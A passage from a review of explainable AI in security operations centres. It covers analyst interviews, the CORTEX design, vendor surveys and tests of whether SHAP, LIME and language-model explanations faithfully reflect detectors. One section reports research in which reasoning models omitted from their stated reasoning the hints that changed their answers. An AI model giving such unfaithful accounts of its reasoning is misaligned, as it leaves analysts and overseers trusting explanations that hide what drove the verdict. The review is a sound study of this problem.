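| Highlighted features | The file contacts a server that attackers are known to use | 15 | 3 |
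| Confidence | The file is malicious with 90 per cent confidence | 14 | 7 |
| Similar cases | The file resembles three known malware files | 16 | 3 |
| History | Earlier attacks in which the same file appeared | 16 | 4 |

Almost all participants approved of every kind of explanation, and the most and least popular kinds were only two people apart, too small a difference to rank them. Ten participants wanted explanations so that they could check the model, and nine so that they could understand the attack. Nobody said that confidence scores help in understanding an attack. One manager would have a person investigate any verdict below 70 per cent confidence, but a researcher said that a figure like 72 per cent made them nervous.

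Participants wanted similar cases to come from their own network and from the last three or four months, because older or unrelated attacks could mislead them. One manager wanted to know which addresses and ports to block, but thought specific advice was riskier than a general explanation. Another pointed out that a tool's advice might contradict a SOC's existing playbooks, which are written procedures for each kind of alert. An engineer worried that a wrong explanation could convince an analyst that a real attack was a false alarm.

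Participants also said they would drop a tool that raised too many false alarms, but not one that missed attacks, partly because other tools might catch what it missed. This preference is reasonable for analysts with a long queue of alerts, but buyers who follow it will favour detectors that raise few alerts, even ones that miss attacks.

Participants did not always find rules easier to understand than machine-learning models. They had trouble with complicated rules and with rules other people had written, and one manager described staff asking a rule's author what it meant. A rule list counts as an interpretable model, but it may be readable mainly to the person who wrote it. This may partly explain why the analysts in Alahmadi's study preferred alarms they had designed themselves.

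In *Towards XAI in the SOC* (2022), a study of explainable AI (XAI), Eriksson and Grov interviewed ten people from one Norwegian SOC about two alerts for a network scan, in which an intruder probes a machine to see which services it runs. The first alert came from a rule that fires when one address sends more than 50 connection requests in a second. The second came from a small neural network, and participants saw it without an explanation, with LIME output, and with SHAP output.

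The SHAP table listed the three highest-scoring features: a protocol code (0.18), a time-to-live value of 254 (0.14) and a TCP window size of zero (0.09). Time-to-live is a counter that limits how many routers a packet can pass through. The rule describes the suspicious activity directly, but an analyst reading the table still has to work out why 254 is suspicious.

The participants found the rule's alert easy to understand and thought the machine-learning alert required more knowledge, but they saw no advantage in analysis time for either. One participant liked SHAP and LIME for pointing to features they would never have thought of checking, and said this sped up their work. Eriksson and Grov did not time the participants. A surprising feature can be either a clue or a quirk of the training data, and the table does not show which.

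Eriksson and Grov had planned to hide the model's workings from analysts and were surprised that many wanted to see more of them. Participants also wanted to know how accurate the model or rule had been, what earlier analysts had concluded about the same kind of alert, and which machines belonged to the organisation. A past accuracy figure would help analysts calibrate their trust in Lee and See's sense, but SHAP does not provide one.

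### Indicators and next steps

In 2025, Rastogi and colleagues published a larger study, with 248 survey responses and interviews with 24 analysts (nine Tier 1, eleven Tier 2 and four Tier 3). The survey included screenshots of two dashboards with feature attributions, confidence scores and attack timelines. Some interviewees also judged sample explanations that a GPT model had written for realistic alerts.

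The interviewees wanted a short summary, next steps and indicators of compromise, which are traces of known attacks such as a malicious domain or the fingerprint of a malware file. One analyst said that "diving into deep algorithm explanations slows me down". A Tier 2 analyst would not look at detailed feature scores first, and few interviewees mentioned using them in real time. Interviewees also wanted tools to connect related alerts into one account of an attack, since a single alert often shows only one step.

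Tier 1 analysts preferred short outputs, Tier 2 analysts preferred a causal account across systems, and Tier 3 analysts wanted the model's internals and its uncertainty. The Tier 3 preference is the least certain because only four Tier 3 analysts took part in interviews. Rastogi and colleagues support these findings with interview quotations but give no survey percentages alongside them, so it is hard to tell how many analysts share each view.

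Analysts can verify an indicator, for example by looking up a domain on a list of known malicious sites, but a next step such as an instruction to isolate a computer gives them nothing to verify. By Fok and Weld's argument, the indicator can improve a decision, while the instruction mostly saves the analyst from having to make one. The instruction may still be useful during a night shift, but the SOC is then relying on the tool's accuracy.

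Rastogi and colleagues also report that participants would accept less accurate outputs if the explanation seemed relevant and cited evidence. One analyst said that extra information that was only 60 per cent accurate could still save time about 60 per cent of the time, and that analysts would learn from experience when to believe it.

The remark makes sense if wrong information is easy to spot. Suppose an alert takes ten minutes to investigate, a correct hint saves six of them, and a wrong one wastes three before the analyst notices. If 60% of hints are correct, the average saving is 0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 3, or 2.4 minutes per alert. But if the analyst notices only half of the wrong hints, they will handle 20 of every 100 alerts using wrong information, and any time saved on those alerts is not a benefit.

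Learning from experience is also hard in triage. An analyst who wrongly escalates an alert will probably hear about it from a colleague, but one who wrongly closes an alert may never find out. The analyst would then learn when the tool raises false alarms but not when it misses a real threat, which is the more dangerous mistake.

Relevance and evidence make an explanation persuasive, and persuasive explanations lower a team's accuracy when the model is weak enough. If analysts accept weaker models because the explanations are good, a vendor could gain acceptance by improving the explanations without improving the detector.

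### The CORTEX proposal

Rastogi and colleagues propose CORTEX ("contextual role and trust aware explanation"), a design that varies the explanation with the analyst's tier, the severity of the alert and the phase of the work. Urgent alerts and first triage get short explanations, and later investigation gets long ones.

CORTEX has four parts. A user profile records each analyst's tier and access rights. A context engine gathers threat intelligence, past incidents and facts about the organisation. An explanation generator assembles text at different levels of detail. A feedback module tracks which panels analysts open and adjusts what they see by default. The design shows a short reason first and more on request, an approach called progressive disclosure that other researchers have since tested in experiments.

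In Rastogi and colleagues' example, a Tier 1 analyst sees that a machine has contacted a known malicious address, with advice to quarantine the machine and escalate. If the analyst escalates, the display expands to show a timeline with earlier failed logins and related threat intelligence. This evidence would help the analyst decide whether to escalate, but it appears only afterwards. Tier 1 analysts also close alerts, possibly without anyone reviewing the decision, so this design shows the least evidence to the people whose mistakes are hardest to catch.

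This matters most when the tool recommends closing an alert. A version of CORTEX that kept "attack" verdicts short and always showed the evidence behind "harmless" ones would fit the theory better, even if analysts liked it less. The feedback module has a related weakness, because the system will learn to hide the evidence panel if busy analysts stop opening it.

Another of their examples shows how easily an attack narrative can go beyond the evidence. The log has three lines: one failed password for the user "admin", a successful switch by "admin" to the root account, which has full control of the system, and an outbound connection. The sample narrative describes "brute-force access" (guessing passwords until one works), although the log shows only one failed attempt and no successful login. It then matches the sequence to a technique for the Windows command shell in ATT&CK, a public catalogue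 of attackers' methods, although the commands are Unix ones. Because the narrative is clear and includes a technique number, a hurried analyst would probably accept it.

Rastogi and colleagues also report a test in a simulated SOC, where analysts triaged ten alerts. Average triage time fell from 4.1 minutes with basic explanations to 3.3 with CORTEX, and a standard workload score fell by 18 per cent. Analysts' trust matched the model's confidence 82 per cent of the time, up from 64. Rastogi and colleagues do not state how many analysts took part or how many decisions were correct. Trust that follows the model's confidence is appropriate only if that confidence is accurate, so the analysts may have worked faster while accepting more of the model's errors.

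### Testing the Trust-Explainability curve

CORTEX draws on what Rastogi and colleagues call the Trust-Explainability curve, in which trust rises as explanations become more detailed and falls when the detail becomes overwhelming. The peak would differ for each kind of analyst, and a good tool would give each kind the level of detail at which their trust is highest.

The curve relating trust to explanation detail comes from interview remarks. Researchers split the transcripts into short statements and labelled each one for how much trust it expressed and how detailed an explanation it was about. They then drew the curve through the average trust scores for low, medium and high detail. They did not randomly assign people to different levels of detail, and the calculation did not include anyone's decisions.

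The appendix prints 20 of the scored remarks, from ten analysts, with trust out of ten:

| Level of detail | Remarks | Average trust |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 | 4.75 |
| Medium | 10 | 6.5 |
| High | 6 | 8.3 |

All six analysts with scores at both medium and high detail scored higher at high detail. The printed evidence therefore does not support the fall, but Rastogi and colleagues say they left out some data for lack of space, so it may be in the remarks they did not print.

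The labels are also hard to interpret. Praise for a box listing immediate actions appears under medium detail for one analyst and high detail for another, although interviewees elsewhere contrasted next steps with long explanations. In one remark under low detail, with a score of 5, the analyst complains about not having access to the fuller explanation. Many remarks concern usefulness and do not mention trust, so the scores may mainly reflect how warmly analysts speak about features they find useful.

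Several interviewees said that too much detail slows analysts down, and they are probably right. That is a reason to keep explanations short, but it doesn't show how much detail works best. Finding out would require randomly varying the amount of detail analysts get, including some wrong verdicts, and counting how often they followed good and bad advice. The amount of detail that produces the most trust could also differ from the amount that produces the most correct decisions.

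### The login alert, rewritten for two readers

The login alert described earlier can show what practitioners are asking for. A contextual explanation for a Tier 1 analyst might read:

> A finance manager's password may have been stolen. Someone used her account to log in to the payments system from Lisbon after several failed attempts, then made a large transfer. Her calendar shows a trip to Lisbon this week, and she makes a payment of this size at the end of every quarter, but nobody has confirmed that she made this one. Phone her on the number in the staff directory. Close the alert if she confirms both the login and the payment. Otherwise, ask finance to hold the payment, and escalate.

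This version leaves out the model's score and its contributions because neither would help the analyst choose. It includes facts the analyst can check in the calendar and payment records, along with what is still unknown. The phone call matters because a thief with the account holder's password might read her calendar and time the login to match the trip. Without the call, the explanation would be a persuasive case for closing the alert.

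A Tier 3 analyst, who may want to know whether the detector needs changing, could get this:

> This login scored 0.60, above the alert threshold of 0.50. In log-odds, the score starts from a base of −4.0. Failed logins followed by a success added 2.1, a new country added 1.6, a large transfer added 1.2, and a company-managed device subtracted 0.5. With a familiar country, the score would have been 0.23. The base assumes that one in 55 logins with none of these features is malicious. If the true rate is one in 10,000, the score should be below 0.01. The model does not use calendars or payment history. Analysts closed two similar alerts on this account last year, one after a phone call and one without a note. It would help to check whether other accounts have logged in from the same address in the past 30 days.

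The second version shows that the detector's base score is inflated and that it lacks payment history. The detector will probably flag this manager whenever she travels at the end of a quarter. Adding payment history would make this less likely and, unlike an exemption, would keep her account under watch.

Only the Tier 3 version mentions the two closed alerts. One of Mink's participants wanted to see how 50 experienced colleagues had prioritised similar alerts, and a Tier 1 analyst might well find that helpful. But an analyst who sees that two colleagues closed an alert may close the next one for that reason alone, even if one of the two never checked theirs.

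Both versions depend on access to calendars, payment records and old tickets. An in-house SOC may get this access, although staff may object to a security tool reading their calendars. Outside providers often will not get it, and many organisations hire them to take the first look at alerts, so the analysts who most need the Tier 1 version may be the least likely to receive it.

### The work of reading explanations

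More recent interviews suggest that explanations also create work. The University at Buffalo's *AI in cybersecurity shifts the burden from alerts to explanations* (2026), an article that AI wrote and university staff edited, describes research by doctoral candidate Raghvendra Singh. He interviewed 32 security professionals, including analysts and heads of security in finance, health care and technology. Singh and Mulgund's earlier conference paper, *How do Cybersecurity Professionals Calibrate Trust and Justification with AI Under Infobesity* (2025), reported the same main ideas from twelve interviews. "Infobesity" means extreme information overload.

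Singh's interviewees described fewer alerts but more to read about each one, including confidence scores, highlighted features and records of where the evidence came from. Singh calls the effort of reading and checking this material "explanation load". If AI reduces a queue of 100 alerts at three minutes each to 25 cases at twelve minutes each, the analyst still works for five hours. Singh did not time anyone, so the interviews do not show whether the real total rises or falls.

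Trust went up after visible successes and down after errors or well-known failures, but a short run of results is weak evidence of a tool's accuracy. A detector that is right 90 per cent of the time will make no mistakes in about 35 per cent of ten-alert runs and two or more in about 26 per cent. A team that judges it by the last ten alerts will trust it too much at some times and too little at others, even though its accuracy has not changed. Eriksson and Grov's participants wanted a long-run accuracy figure for each type of alert, which would make trust steadier.

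Professionals also cared whether they could defend a decision to regulators, lawyers or auditors. Some organisations require second opinions, or formal documentation when someone overrides the AI. The paperwork makes people accountable, but it also makes disagreeing with the AI more work than agreeing. By the cost-benefit account of Vasconcelos and colleagues, an analyst with a full queue will then accept more of the AI's verdicts, including wrong ones. Asking for a short reason whether the analyst agrees or disagrees would remove the difference in effort.

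### Vendor surveys of autumn 2026

In autumn 2026 two companies that sell AI for security operations published surveys. The first, Swimlane, polled 500 security professionals and leaders in the US and UK, all at organisations that already use AI. *AI Boosts SOC Analyst Capacity but Limits Skill Development* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that 92 per cent of them were confident they could identify an incorrect or incomplete AI recommendation.

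Swimlane did not test whether they could. People in Buçinca's experiment often failed to, but they were not security professionals, who may do better in their own field. The 92 per cent figure measures confidence, and confident people may check less.

*Many expect AI in the SOC to make entry jobs harder* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 48 per cent of respondents would rely on their own judgement if an AI recommendation conflicted with the evidence or could disrupt the business. Few said they simply go along with the AI unless it is wrong. Respondents' greatest worry about expanding AI use was that analysts would rely on it too heavily.

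About a quarter of respondents said AI had limited their ability to build skills, yet 91 per cent of them were satisfied with their jobs, compared with 92 per cent of those who said it had helped them learn. Job satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to whether analysts are keeping the skills they need to catch the AI's mistakes. Leaders were also more positive than practitioners. Three-quarters said their organisation used AI extensively across several security functions, compared with about half of practitioners, although the two groups came from different organisations. Kokulu and colleagues found a similar gap in 2019, when 78 per cent of managers and 33 per cent of analysts complained of too little automation.

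The second survey was by Dropzone AI, which sells AI software that investigates alerts. Kelly (2026), in *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*, reports that 39 per cent of respondents had AI in full production. The survey put the share of alerts that nobody investigates or validates at 55 per cent, similar to the 62 per cent that Rastogi and colleagues cite from earlier work. Only 2 per cent of organisations said they fully investigate every alert. Dropzone has an interest in reporting a large share of uninvestigated alerts, since its product is meant to reduce it.

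If the figure is even roughly right, many alerts never reach an analyst who could read an explanation. A reason would first help someone decide which of those alerts to open, and few of the interview studies asked about this use.

### Who answered, and what they saw

Most of the researchers found participants through people they knew. Rastogi and colleagues used snowball sampling, in which respondents pass the invitation on to their contacts. Kokulu and colleagues also used it to reach managers and analysts at the same organisation. Alahmadi and colleagues asked senior staff, who then chose or approached the analysts. Ten of Mink's 18 participants came from Upwork, a website for freelancers, and only two were working as security analysts. These methods are understandable because SOC staff are hard to recruit, but analysts who dislike research, AI or their employer are probably missing from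 the samples.

Snowball samples also contain less information than their size suggests, because people who know each other often share an employer, a tool and an opinion. A standard approximation for the effective sample size is:

effective sample = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here n is the number of respondents, m is the number of people in each connected group, and ρ is how similar the answers are within a group, from 0 to 1. If 248 respondents came in groups of ten with ρ at 0.2, their answers would be equivalent to about 89 independent answers. The formula corrects only for similarity within groups, not for the absence of people who were never invited.

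The findings depend as much on what participants saw as on who they were. Participants looked at screenshots, descriptions and sample text, usually without a queue of alerts waiting. In all four of Mink's standard examples, the model had correctly called a file malicious, so people were judging explanations where being persuaded does the least harm. A fairer test would include a convincing explanation for closing an alert about a real attack, without telling participants it was there.

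Even when people report their preferences accurately, what they prefer may not be what helps them most, as happened in Buçinca's experiment. Interviewees can also misjudge what they would use. Researchers have to observe whether analysts open a panel of feature scores on a working day, as they did when Sandia National Laboratories in the United States added such scores to its analysts' existing software.

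## Technical tests: whether explanations match the model

Interviews can show whether analysts like an explanation, but not whether it is faithful to the detector. Finding that out takes technical tests.

### Removing the features an explanation names

To test whether an explanation is faithful, researchers usually remove from the case the features that the explanation ranks highest, then run the model again. If the explanation is faithful, the model's score should fall quickly, because those features produced it.

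Suppose two tools explain the same alert, which the login model described earlier scored at 0.60. Tool A ranks the failed logins first, then the new country, then the large transfer. Tool B ranks the company-managed device first, then the transfer, then the country.

| Features removed | Score, tool A's ranking | Score, tool B's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Top one | 0.15 | 0.71 |
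| Top two | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| Top three | 0.01 | 0.13 |

Over the three removals, the score averages 0.07 for tool A and 0.42 for tool B, so tool A is more faithful. Removing tool B's top feature, the managed device, raises the score because that feature counted against an attack. Both scores end up low because removing enough features clears any alert, so the test depends on how fast the score falls.

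Two related measures use a number of features chosen in advance. Comprehensiveness is how far the model's score falls when the researcher removes the features the explanation names, and sufficiency is how far it falls when the researcher keeps only those features. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. With two features each, tool A has a comprehensiveness of 0.56 and a sufficiency of 0.17, and tool B has the reverse.

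Removal tests are harder to interpret when features interact. In the earlier example, a new country and a large transfer added 2.8 to the score together but only 0.4 and 0.2 separately. Removing the country lowers the score by 2.6 and removing the transfer lowers it by 2.4, a total of 5.0, although the two together added only 2.8. If two features carry the same information, removing either one may leave the score unchanged, even though the model depends on that information.

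The researcher also has to replace the removed feature's value with something, such as zero, the average value or a value from another case. A network record with no protocol, or with an average of several protocols, cannot exist, and the model was not trained on such records.

### Stability, sparsity and speed

An explanation method can be stable in two senses. The first is that it gives the same explanation each time it runs on the same alert. LIME and some versions of SHAP randomly alter the input, so their explanations can differ between runs, and two analysts who open the same alert could see different reasons. Researchers measure this kind of stability by the overlap between the top features of each run. The second sense is that the explanation stays similar when small changes to the input don't affect the verdict. Attackers can exploit instability of this kind by crafting inputs that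 change the explanation but not the verdict.

A stable explanation is easier to trust but may still be wrong. *Modeling Explainability in Security Analytics for Interpretability, Trustworthiness, and Usability* (Bhusal, Shin and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier findings that some methods give nearly the same explanation after researchers replace a trained network's parameters with random numbers. Such an explanation cannot depend much on what the model learned.

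Sparsity is the extent to which an explanation attributes most of a prediction to a few features. For one malicious Android app, a sparse method marked 14 features as relevant, while another method marked 2,048, too many for any analyst to review.

Speed, measured as the time each explanation takes, depends on the model as well as the method. In *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, Tolay (2026) timed TreeSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for models made of decision trees, on 5,000 records of traffic from internet-connected devices. It took 701 seconds for a random forest and 1.5 seconds for XGBoost, which builds its trees one after another to correct earlier errors. At the random forest's speed, explaining all 100,000 daily events in the earlier example would take almost four hours, and explaining only the 109 alerts about 15 seconds.

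Explaining only alerts leaves out the attacks that the detector missed, which its engineers most need to understand. Tolay tested ways of choosing which extra records to explain. On a test set that was half attacks, covering about 90 per cent of the missed attacks took 68 to 72 per cent of the computing time needed to explain every record. The random forest took longer to explain than the other model, but its explanations were more stable, so a SOC that chooses a detector for fast explanations may get less consistent ones.

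### Comparisons on security models

Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019) made the most systematic early comparison in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*. They rebuilt four neural-network systems from earlier research: two that detect malicious Android apps, one that detects malicious PDF files and one that finds vulnerabilities in source code. They ran six explanation methods on each.

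Three of the methods need access to the network's internals. The gradient method measures how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each input. Integrated gradients adds up those sensitivities along a path from a blank input to the real one. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output score among the units of each layer in turn, working back to the inputs. The other three, LIME, SHAP and LEMNA, need only the model's outputs for many altered copies of the case.

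The table gives averages over the four systems. The removal column summarises how much of the original score remains as the researchers remove more features, so lower is better.

| Method | Needs model internals | Score left after removals | Overlap of top features between runs | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Yes | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.3 |
| LRP | Yes | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
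| Gradients | Yes | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.005 |
| LIME | No | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.2 |
| LEMNA | No | 0.70 | 0.29 | 180 |
| SHAP | No | 0.82 | 0.28 | 4.8 |

SHAP, the method with the strongest mathematical guarantees, did worst on the removal test. Those guarantees do not cover the sampled estimates that Warnecke and colleagues used, on apps with up to half a million features. TreeSHAP does not sample in this way, so these results are little evidence of how well SHAP works on tree-based detectors.

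The three methods that rely on altered copies were also weakest at explaining "harmless" verdicts, where a SOC most needs evidence for triage. They learn from copies that get the opposite verdict, but deleting features from a harmless app rarely makes it look malicious. For one Android detector, only 31 per cent of harmless apps had at least one in twenty altered copies classed as malicious. For many of the rest, the methods returned an empty or meaningless explanation.

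A SOC that buys a commercial detector usually cannot see its internals. Warnecke and colleagues tried training a copy on a detector's outputs and explaining the copy instead. About 70 per cent of the copy's top ten features matched the original's for Android malware, and about 55 per cent for PDF files. The researchers judged this better than explanation methods that use only the outputs, but three to five of the ten reasons would still be wrong.

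To study disagreement between methods more closely, Bhusal and colleagues trained a network on 11.2 million log entries from a large file-storage system and used seven methods to explain why it had flagged one sequence of ten events. Three gave the most weight to the first event, a routine message about receiving a block of data. Others scored the same event as evidence against an anomaly. An eighth method, DeepAID, searched for the nearest normal sequence and replaced the exception that followed the ten events with a message that a check had succeeded. Such disagreements also confuse analysts who see two methods side by side.

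Bhusal and colleagues showed the log explanations to a security expert with more than ten years' experience, who said the first event should not have been a top choice. Another expert reviewed explanations for a PDF malware detector that was 99.6 per cent accurate, and would use only the methods that ranked the average position of images first. The researchers rated the explanations' coherence with expert knowledge as low for logs and medium for PDF files. They rated how well an analyst could act on the explanations as low to medium at best.

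Each task had only one expert, so these results are anecdotal, but they show that explanations faithful to the model can conflict with what experts expect. If a detector relies on something irrelevant, a faithful explanation will look wrong to an expert. An expert who keeps only the methods that match their expectations would discard the ones that reveal the flaw.

### Newer tests and impossible records

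Removal tests and sampling methods both query the model about altered records, which can break the rules of network traffic. A standard method may query the model about a record whose smallest packet is larger than its average packet, or one that has TCP flags but uses a different protocol. In *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026) proved that two detectors can agree on every possible record and still get different explanations if the method also queries impossible ones.

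El-Mahmoud and colleagues then changed LIME so that its altered copies obeyed the rules, and compared it with standard LIME on four public traffic datasets and three kinds of model. In six of the twelve comparisons, standard LIME named exactly the same top features on every run. With valid copies, the average overlap between runs in those six cases fell to 0.575, so the perfect repeatability had depended on how LIME made its copies. The test does not separate the effect of the rules from that of the sampling, because the researchers changed both at once.

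The faithfulness measure was the correlation between a feature's importance and the fall in score after its removal. For LIME, this correlation changed sign in 5 of the 12 comparisons, including all four with neural networks, so the choice of altered copies determined whether LIME appeared to describe the model or contradict it. The removal test replaced features with average values, which can also be impossible, so it does not settle which version was right. SHAP's results barely changed, averaging 0.63 before and 0.62 after for the neural networks.

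*Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (Mohseni, Raff and Gaur, 2026) identifies a different problem with SHAP. Features of a program file overlap heavily. For example, compressing the file changes its byte counts, randomness and readable text all at once. Treating features as independent means filling in a missing feature with values from unrelated files, and so running the model on files that could not exist. Conditional SHAP instead uses only values that normally occur together with the known ones, but this assigns importance to features that merely accompany the ones the model uses.

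For conditional SHAP, Mohseni and colleagues proved that if m features carry exactly the same information, each gets 1/m of the credit, even if the model uses only one of them. Suppose the login system also records the network provider, a new country always comes with a new provider, and the model ignores the provider. Conditional SHAP would then split the country's 1.6 into about 0.8 for the country and 0.8 for the provider. The transfer, at 1.2, would move above the country in the analyst's list, although the model had not changed. The credit for an unused feature can also change sign when the background data change.

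To test how duplicate features affect SHAP values, researchers added copies of features from a public collection of Windows program files. Detection performance stayed the same, but 20 original features lost 49.5 per cent of their credit when each had one copy, close to the predicted half. With XGBoost the loss was erratic, and some groups of features lost more than 80 per cent. Part of the shift may accurately reflect the model, because a tree-based model trained on two identical columns can use either. An analyst who compares bar lengths in a SHAP chart would still be misled about which evidence mattered, so engineers should group overlapping features before they show SHAP values.

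### Methods designed for security data

LEMNA, published in 2018, was one of the first explanation methods for security models. LIME fits one additive model around a case, which works badly if the detector behaves very differently on nearby cases. LEMNA instead fits a weighted mixture of several additive models. It also pushes neighbouring features towards similar weights, which suits sequences such as program code, where one instruction means little without those around it. However, Warnecke and colleagues found that LEMNA did worse than LIME on removal, stability and speed, and that giving neighbours similar weights made it highlight many tokens at once.

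Wei and colleagues designed *xNIDS* (2023) for network detectors that use earlier traffic to judge each record. An explanation limited to the latest record could miss the cause of the alert, so xNIDS also alters the earlier traffic to look for the part that influenced the decision. It treats related features as groups and turns the result into rules that a firewall can apply. A rule is more useful than a bar chart for stopping an attack, but one based on a mistaken explanation can block legitimate traffic.

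Another approach uses logic to find a minimal set of features that is enough to determine the model's verdict. *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* (2025) compares SHAP with such a method, VoTE-XAI, on attacks against mobile networks. VoTE-XAI's explanations for attacks of the same type were more alike than SHAP's, and they included several features that match how the attacks work but that SHAP missed.

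### Finding flaws in the detector

If removal tests show that an explanation matches the model, engineers can use it to check whether the model has learned anything sensible. Warnecke and colleagues found features unrelated to security that contributed strongly in all four systems. The PDF detector gave weight to the number of pages in US letter format. An Android detector treated the combination of a touchscreen, a launcher icon and internet access as a sign of a harmless app, although malicious apps often have all three.

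Other findings were more reassuring. For one family of Android malware, the explanations pointed to the instructions that intercept text messages and phone calls. The PDF detector relied on JavaScript, which malicious PDFs often use. In the dataset, 88 per cent of the malicious files contained it, compared with 6 per cent of the harmless ones, but an attacker who hid the JavaScript could probably get past the detector.

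Explaining one case at a time can miss a flaw that affects the whole model. *AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs et al., 2022) presents Trustee, a tool that trains a decision tree to imitate a black-box model and keeps the tree small enough for a person to read. Engineers can then look for branches that make no sense for security. Jacobs and colleagues used it to find that several published traffic classifiers had learned shortcuts and chance patterns in their datasets, which would not hold on a real network. Because the tree is an approximation, engineers have to check how often its verdicts match the model's before they draw conclusions from it.

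A model can easily learn a shortcut from a laboratory dataset. If all the attack traffic comes from one machine, its packets may share a time-to-live value that has nothing to do with the attack. The value of 254 that SHAP highlighted for participants in Eriksson and Grov's study could be such a shortcut. An engineer could test this by checking whether attacks on other networks have the same value.

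Flawed evaluation data can also hide a model's shortcuts. Tolay found that 55 per cent of the valid records in a widely used dataset of device traffic were exact duplicates. If an engineer splits such a dataset at random, the same record can appear in both the training and test sets, so a model that has memorised it will look accurate.

Nadeem and colleagues give a tutorial on finding and removing irrelevant features from a network detector, and include cases where the explanations would lead the detector's designer to the wrong conclusion. Only 22 per cent of the studies they classified supported designers. Designers can use explanations more easily than analysts because they know the features, can run further tests and can retrain the model after finding a flaw.

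### Prototypes that add context or written reasons

Many prototypes built for analysts never reach them. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 87 core studies and found that only a small subset had evidence from real operations. Three recent prototypes show the extent of such testing.

*PROVEX* (Dhanuka and Rastogi, 2025) explains alerts from a detector that represents a computer's activity as a graph, with processes, files and network addresses as points and events as the links between them. The detector predicts the type of each event and raises an alert when too many predictions fail. The paper applied several explanation methods to a recorded attack from a 2018 exercise, in which a web server started a command shell and sent data out. Comprehensiveness was 0.82 and sufficiency was 0.15,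 both good results.

They also removed individual links and reran the detector. Without the link from the web server to the shell, the anomaly score fell by 78 per cent and the alert disappeared. Removing the shell's link to a suspicious file cut the score by 52 per cent, and removing its link to an outside address cut it by 41 per cent. Removing links that PROVEX had ranked as unimportant changed the score by 3 per cent or less. The three large falls add up to 171 per cent, so the links affect the score jointly and an analyst should not read the percentages as shares of it.

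Dhanuka and Rastogi tested PROVEX on one attack on one machine. Explaining an event takes three to five seconds, though one run without a graphics processor took about 30 seconds. They left the analysts' dashboard for future work and did no formal user study. They found that PROVEX explained false alarms as faithfully as correct alerts. When the detector flagged unusual but harmless maintenance, the explanation showed the unusual links, which an analyst could easily take as support for the alert.

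PAIEL deals with a different problem, that of language models misreading network data. In an example from *Towards Explainable Network Intrusion Detection using Large Language Models* (2024), the model mistook protocol number 139 for NetBIOS, an unrelated Windows networking service that uses port 139. In *eX-NIDS* (2025), the model Llama 3 called port 54611 unusual, although computers routinely pick such ports for outgoing connections. Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes, but a hurried analyst may not notice the ones that remain. *eX-NIDS* adds field meanings, protocol names and facts about the addresses to the prompt.

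Kaneko, Okada and colleagues, in *PAIEL*, take a similar approach to raw packets, giving the language model both background knowledge about the protocol and the packet's structure. Their explanations scored better than those of ordinary language-model set-ups in human and automatic ratings, and both kinds of context were necessary. PAIEL is also the only one of the three prototypes that analysts tried. The paper reports that SOC analysts found it practical, but a practical tool does not necessarily improve their decisions.

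The third prototype, AIDR, triages alerts and gives three to five short reasons with each verdict. In *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) first had a language model write 10 to 15 steps of reasoning for each training alert. They kept the steps that most affected the model's probability of the right answer, relative to their length, and trained smaller models on this shortened reasoning. AIDR graded the risk of 94.2 per cent of alerts correctly and answered in 2.3 seconds, compared with 90.1 per cent and 3.9 seconds for a model trained on long reasoning.

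Zhao and colleagues write that the short reasons improve analysts' confidence, but their evaluation covers accuracy, speed and robustness, not analysts' use of the tool. AIDR also missed 6.5 per cent of the high-risk and critical alerts, and its reasons for those verdicts would be as short and clear as the rest.

### Whether written reasons are faithful

In systems like *eX-NIDS*, one model detects the attack and a language model then explains it. The language model receives the flagged record but not how the detector scored it, so it may give reasons that played no part in the verdict. Its text may explain well why the traffic is suspicious, but the analyst cannot tell from it whether the detector relied on those facts or on an artefact.

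When a single language model gives both the reasons and the verdict, the reasons could in principle be faithful. Chen and colleagues tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints about the answer to test questions and looking at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. The questions were not about security and both models are now old, so the percentages do not apply to current triage tools, but the experiment shows that a fluent chain of reasoning can leave out what decided the answer.

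AIDR is trained to write its reasons before its verdict, which gives some grounds to expect a link between the two. Without the compact reasoning, accuracy in grading risk fell from 94.2 to 89.1 per cent. This shows that training on reasons helped overall, but not that a particular reason led to a particular verdict. Zhao and colleagues also chose the most influential steps using a different model from the one that triages the alerts.

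A SOC could test its own assistant much as Chen and colleagues did, by adding a note to an alert saying that a colleague had closed a similar one, then checking whether the verdict changes and whether the written reasons mention the note. It could also delete a fact cited in the reasons. If the login assistant cites the failed logins but gives the same verdict with the same confidence without them, either they did not matter or other evidence was enough by itself. Deleting the other evidence as well would show which.

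### Faithful explanations that do not help

Warnecke and colleagues' tests of a vulnerability detector show that a faithful explanation can still be unhelpful to its reader. Integrated gradients did well on the removal test, but it highlighted many semicolons, brackets and equals signs. An engineer can infer from these highlights that the model has fitted quirks of its training data, but a programmer who has to fix the vulnerability learns almost nothing from them. The detector also truncates long pieces of code, so the highlighted text may not contain the mistake.

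The login model's table has the same limit. It passes any removal test, but it cannot show whether the finance manager made the payment.

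## Experiments with security analysts

Technical tests can show whether an explanation matches the detector, but not whether it helps analysts make better decisions. To test that, researchers give people alerts with known causes, vary what the participants see, and count their mistakes. Few have done this with working analysts, who are hard to recruit and whose employers rarely share alerts.

### Right decisions without the right reasons

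The study of 12 analysts by Moosmann and colleagues, described earlier, is a useful baseline because the analysts worked without AI. In April 2025, they had 30 minutes to assess the six cases, with their usual access to the logs and the equipment register. For each case, they decided whether the alarm was true or false and wrote down why.

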